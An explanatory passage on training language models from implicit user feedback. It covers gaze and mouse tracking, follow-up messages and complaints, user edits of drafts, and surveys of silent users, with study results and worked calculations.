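Mouse and eye movements can show roughly how far someone read before they left. A follow-up message or an edit can show what they thought was wrong with an answer, and a company can also ask users directly. Each of these methods reduces users' privacy, costs money or tries users' patience, and most of them miss the people who leave after one answer.

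### Gaze and mouse movement

The Cornell search experiments needed a laboratory eye-tracker, but Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used people's own webcams in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*. Workers on Mechanical Turk chose topics, asked language models at least three questions about each and said which answers they preferred. The website recorded, about ten times a second, which part of the text the worker was looking at and pointing to. The dataset, IFLLM, contains 1,336 questions from 59 people. Workers saw two answers side by side for 695 of the questions.

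The researchers trained several reward models to predict which of the two answers the worker preferred. They then used the predictions to train eight small language models with a form of direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. As in the pairwise film model, only the difference between two scores matters. Here the difference is:

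m = β × (log(P(preferred) ÷ P₀(preferred)) − log(P(rejected) ÷ P₀(rejected)))

Here P is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, P₀ is the starting model's probability and β is a constant. GPT-4.1 mini scored the language models' answers out of ten before and after this training:

| What the reward model used | Correct predictions | Gain in score after training |
|---|---|---|
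| Text of the answers | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze, without mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse, without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
| Gaze and mouse | 64% | 0.19 |
| (Workers' stated preferences) | – | 0.11 |

The 64% comes from a random forest, which combines many simple decision trees. It used the answers' lengths and measurements such as how far the worker had read and how long they had spent on each answer, but not the text itself. A language model given both the text and these measurements was right only 59% of the time. The 64% is probably a little too high, because the researchers picked the 50 most useful measurements from data that included their test cases. Without that selection, the random forest was right 61% of the time.

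More accurate predictions did not always lead to better training. Adding gaze to the mouse data raised accuracy slightly but nearly halved the gain from training, perhaps because the model had fitted noise in the webcam data. Training on the workers' stated preferences gave a gain of only 0.11, even though the reward models were meant to predict them. Chang and colleagues suggest that the predictions worked better because they included a measure of confidence that the training could use. The gains have standard errors of about 0.05, so the advantage of mouse data over text is unlikely to be chance.

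Some workers read the answer steadily to the end, some stopped partway and went back, and some barely read it. On short answers, the mouse's position was a poor indicator of where they were looking. Longer answers scrolled inside a box, so workers had to keep the mouse over the text, and the mouse followed their reading much more closely.

A developer could use gaze and mouse data to leave out answers that a particular user hardly read. But the data are much less useful for judging quality when only one answer is on the screen, as is usually the case in chat. When workers rated single answers from one to five, gaze and mouse data explained only about 5% of the variation in their ratings.

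The sample is also small and unusually attentive. 27 people completed 80% of the tasks, and workers had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation. The researchers removed 24 other workers after checking how much of the answers they had looked at and how well they summarised the conversation. The removed workers may have been the most similar to users who leave without responding.

Webcam tracking requires a camera pointed at the user's face and a calibration in every session. Mouse tracking needs neither, but it is easier to do without users noticing, and Chang and colleagues warn that their results could encourage companies to track people without consent. Their reward model needs someone to read each answer before it can make a prediction, so it can label answers in a log but cannot score the new answers an assistant writes during reinforcement learning.

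### What the next message shows

A follow-up message needs no extra equipment. Liu and colleagues annotated 109 conversations from two public collections: LMSYS, from a site where people compare models, and WildChat, from a free chatbot. They labelled every user message after the first as praise, no feedback or one of four kinds of negative feedback. A user could reword the request, point out a mistake, correct it or ask for something that was missing. The table gives the number of messages that contained any feedback:

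| User message | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 | 30 of 34 |
| Third | 26 of 32 | 24 of 30 |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 | 26 of 29 |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 | 85 of 86 |

Most of this feedback was negative. The shares for later messages may be too high, because these counts cover only 327 of the 433 messages the paper lists. If the other 106 were all late messages without feedback, the share for the fifth message onwards would be about half.

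These figures also describe only users who continued the conversation. Every WildChat conversation in the sample had a second user message, and the LMSYS conversations came from an earlier study that had already found feedback in them. Jin and colleagues report that in the full collections, more than 60% of WildChat conversations and 67% of LMSYS conversations end after one exchange.

Even when people do reply, their messages may not reveal what they thought. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya et al., 2026) tested how well various models could pick out user messages that followed a dissatisfying answer. It used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. On a measure close to the average precision in the film study, random guessing would score 17.8%, the share of the 824 user messages that followed such an answer. GPT-5.1 scored 26% when it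 saw only the user's message, and the best method scored 33%.

A small model that saw only the assistant's answer scored 32%, so on this small dataset the user's reply added little to what a model could guess from the answer alone.

Politeness can also make a failure look like a success. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated small assistants that trained each night on the attempts users seemed to approve of. In a customer-service test, the customers could not see whether the assistant had completed the task in the company's database. A separate model read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant. Users' reactions can't show whether a task succeeded if the users don't know themselves. The system did not learn from silence, which the study of dog trainers also found safer than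 guessing.

### When the content of a complaint helps

Liu and colleagues tested whether a complaint could help to write a better training example. They took requests whose answers had drawn negative feedback and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, either from the original request alone or with the user's feedback in view. They then trained two older models, Vicuna and Mistral, to give the new answers. For comparison, they also used new answers to randomly chosen requests. With the WildChat data, the scores were:

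| Training answers | MTBench, Vicuna | MTBench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped on MTBench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, but hurt on WildBench, whose questions are about five times as long. With the LMSYS data, it also lowered both WildBench scores, and on MTBench it helped only Vicuna.

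Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow the instructions less closely. For example, a user might ask for a retirement message for a colleague, then add that the colleague is moving to Spain. A message that mentions Spain is better for this user, but a model trained to write it from the first request alone learns to invent details. When a reward model judged the WildChat answers by the original request, it preferred the answer written with feedback only 9% of the time.

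Faulty labels probably made this worse. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to find feedback, but it detected only 36% of the feedback in the annotated conversations. About four in ten of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, propose dividing each follow-up into parts. A correction that any good answer to the original request would need changes the assistant's normal behaviour. An optional preference goes to a second component, which learns when that preference applies. A new or unrelated request has no effect. The destination in Spain would be either an optional preference or a new request, because a good answer to the original request does not need it.

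### Learning from dissatisfaction

In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used users' complaints to improve results on WildBench. Their data came from 88,920 WildChat conversations that GPT-4 had helped to label. Users expressed dissatisfaction in about 12% of these and satisfaction in 5%, so complaints provided more examples than praise did.

DRIFT first trains the model on 491 cases where a revised answer had turned a dissatisfied user into a satisfied one. It then builds pairs of answers, using the answer a user complained about as the rejected one. The current model writes the preferred answer after seeing the whole conversation and an instruction to improve on the old answer. DRIFT then trains the model on these pairs with DPO. In the next round, the updated model writes new preferred answers, while the rejected ones stay the same.

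After two rounds, the WildBench score of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 48.7 to 51.7, and that of a 14-billion-parameter model rose from 55.1 to 58.3. On another test, AlpacaEval 2, the smaller model's win rate rose from 37.7% to 46.6%. With a correction for answer length, it rose only from 39.7% to 42.7%, so longer answers probably account for much of the gain.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. DRIFT's gains are relative to the model before training. By that standard, Mistral also improved greatly on WildBench when Liu and colleagues trained it on answers written with feedback, though Vicuna got worse. Their negative result comes from a harder comparison, with answers that GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, wrote without seeing the user's complaint. Training on those answers worked better than training on answers adjusted to suit the complaint.

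The methods also use complaints differently. Liu and colleagues' models learn to copy an answer that may respond to something the user had not yet said. DRIFT mainly uses a complaint to identify an old answer to move away from. When Wang and colleagues had the model write its preferred answers without seeing the complaint, the results were only slightly worse, so the complaint's content contributed little to DRIFT's gains.

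It is less clear how much the dissatisfaction itself contributed. DRIFT worked about as well on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4's scores rather than users' reactions determined which answers were rejected. The larger model scored 59.3 on WildBench after training on that data, slightly higher than after training on real complaints. Much of the improvement may come from training a model to prefer its own new answers to those of older models. Using randomly chosen old answers as the rejected ones would test this.

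A third method does seem to benefit from what users say. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, have a model reconsider each token of a logged answer after seeing the user's next message:

signal for a token = log P(token, given the follow-up) − log P(token, without it)

Suppose a user asks for a one-word answer, gets a full sentence and complains. If the first unnecessary word had a probability of 40% before the complaint and 10% after it, its signal is log(0.1 ÷ 0.4), or about −1.4, and training makes that word less likely. If the user changes the subject instead, the probabilities should stay almost the same, so the message has little effect on training.

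Training on 14,000 WildChat conversations raised one model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 49.3 to 51.9 and its score on hard prompts from 14.0 to 15.5, without help from a stronger model. A smaller model improved on AlpacaEval 2 but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on the hard prompts. The researchers started with about 20,000 conversations but left out some 6,000 because the user had not replied to the first answer, so silent users had no influence on the result.

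### Learning from edits

When an assistant drafts an email or a report, the user may correct the draft before using it. The corrected text is rarely the best possible version, so training a model to copy it exactly could teach the model the remaining faults. *Coactive Learning*, by Shivaswamy and Joachims, proposes a method of the same name for systems such as search engines. The method assumes only that the user's version is better than the original.

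Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, apply the idea to language models. Each edit gives a preference pair, with the edited text as the preferred answer and the draft as the rejected one, and DPO trains the model on these pairs. They measure how informative an edit is by the share of the possible improvement that it makes:

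α = (quality of edit − quality of draft) ÷ (best possible quality − quality of draft)

If the draft deserves 4 out of 10, the edit 5 and the best possible text 9, then α is 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2. The algorithm does not need to know these scores. If every edit achieves at least some share α, apart from occasional errors, the researchers prove that:

average shortfall from the best text ≤ (average error in edits + average error in learned preferences) ÷ α

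Small improvements are therefore enough to learn from, but a smaller α weakens the guarantee. When α is 0.2, errors count five times as much as they would if every edit were perfect.

In a test on summaries, a simulated user replaced each draft with a slightly better one. GPT-4 rated the trained model's summaries above the starting model's 67% of the time, compared with 56% after training on choices between two of the model's own drafts. Training on the replacements still gave 67% when the feedback was noisier and some replacements were worse than the drafts. The model could also learn when the simulated user rewrote only the last five tokens.

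Another language model made all these improvements, and real users' edits are less tidy. People add names and private details, which would cause the same problem as the move to Spain. They may also paste the draft into an email and edit it there, where the assistant's developer can't see the changes.

A draft that the user does not edit produces no preference pair, whether it was perfect or hopeless. People probably tend to edit drafts that are nearly right and abandon those that would take too long to fix. A model trained on edits could therefore get better at details without learning to avoid its worst failures.

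### Asking people who stayed silent

Follow-up messages have the same limitation, because the people who send them may differ from those who leave. Someone who complains may care more about the task or have more faith that the assistant can fix the answer. Collecting more follow-ups won't show how satisfied the silent users were.

A company can measure the difference by asking a random sample of the people who left. Suppose 10,000 people get an answer, and 4,000 of them send another message. The company already knows that 60% of those 4,000 were satisfied. It picks 1,000 of the 6,000 silent users at random and asks whether the answer gave them what they needed. Only 300 respond, and 240 of them say yes. What this implies about silent users depends on the 700 who did not respond:

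| If the 700 were | Share of silent users who were satisfied |
|---|---|
| All dissatisfied | 24% |
| As satisfied as the 300 | 80% |
| All satisfied | 94% |

So the survey alone can't show whether silent users were more or less satisfied than those who sent another message. Asking more people in the same way would not help if most still refused to answer.

The company can instead make a greater effort with a few of the refusers. Suppose it picks 100 of the 700 at random and offers to pay them for an answer. Eighty respond, and 44 say yes. Even if the last 20 were all dissatisfied or all satisfied, between 44% and 64% of those 100 were satisfied. If the 100 are typical of the refusers, the figure for all silent users is:

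lowest = 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 44% = 55%

highest = 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 64% = 69%

Chance adds about seven percentage points of error in either direction, mostly because the second sample is small. Silent users now look about as satisfied as those who sent another message. The first 300 responses alone would have made them look 20 points more satisfied. The calculation counts each of the 100 people as seven refusers, which is a form of inverse propensity weighting. Here the company knows each person's chance of being selected because it set that chance itself.

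The same kind of survey can correct a reward model that learns from what users copy. In an earlier example, a short answer satisfied 80% of users and a long one satisfied 50%, but people copied the long answer almost twice as often. Among those who did not copy, 76% were satisfied with the short answer and 29% with the long one. A survey of silent users could reveal this difference that copy rates don't show. The company would need to sample each kind of answer separately and get enough responses about each.

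Users' own accounts can also be better training material than their messages. Jin and colleagues improved disliked answers using either the users' next messages or their private notes, then trained a small model on the improved answers. The model won 47.9% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard test when trained on answers improved with the notes, and 44.0% when trained on those improved with the messages. The notes also revealed more disliked answers, so having more training examples may explain part of the difference.

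Sampling keeps interruptions rare. Using paid judges, like those who labelled Microsoft's search sessions, would avoid interruptions altogether, but judges can only guess what a user thought.

The company also has to decide when to ask. Asking too early may interrupt someone who was about to reply, but waiting for the next visit will miss people who never come back. The company could reach some of those people by messaging a random sample of users soon after they leave, if it has their contact details and permission to use them. Users who believed a wrong answer will say it helped, so the company also needs to check a sample of answers for accuracy.
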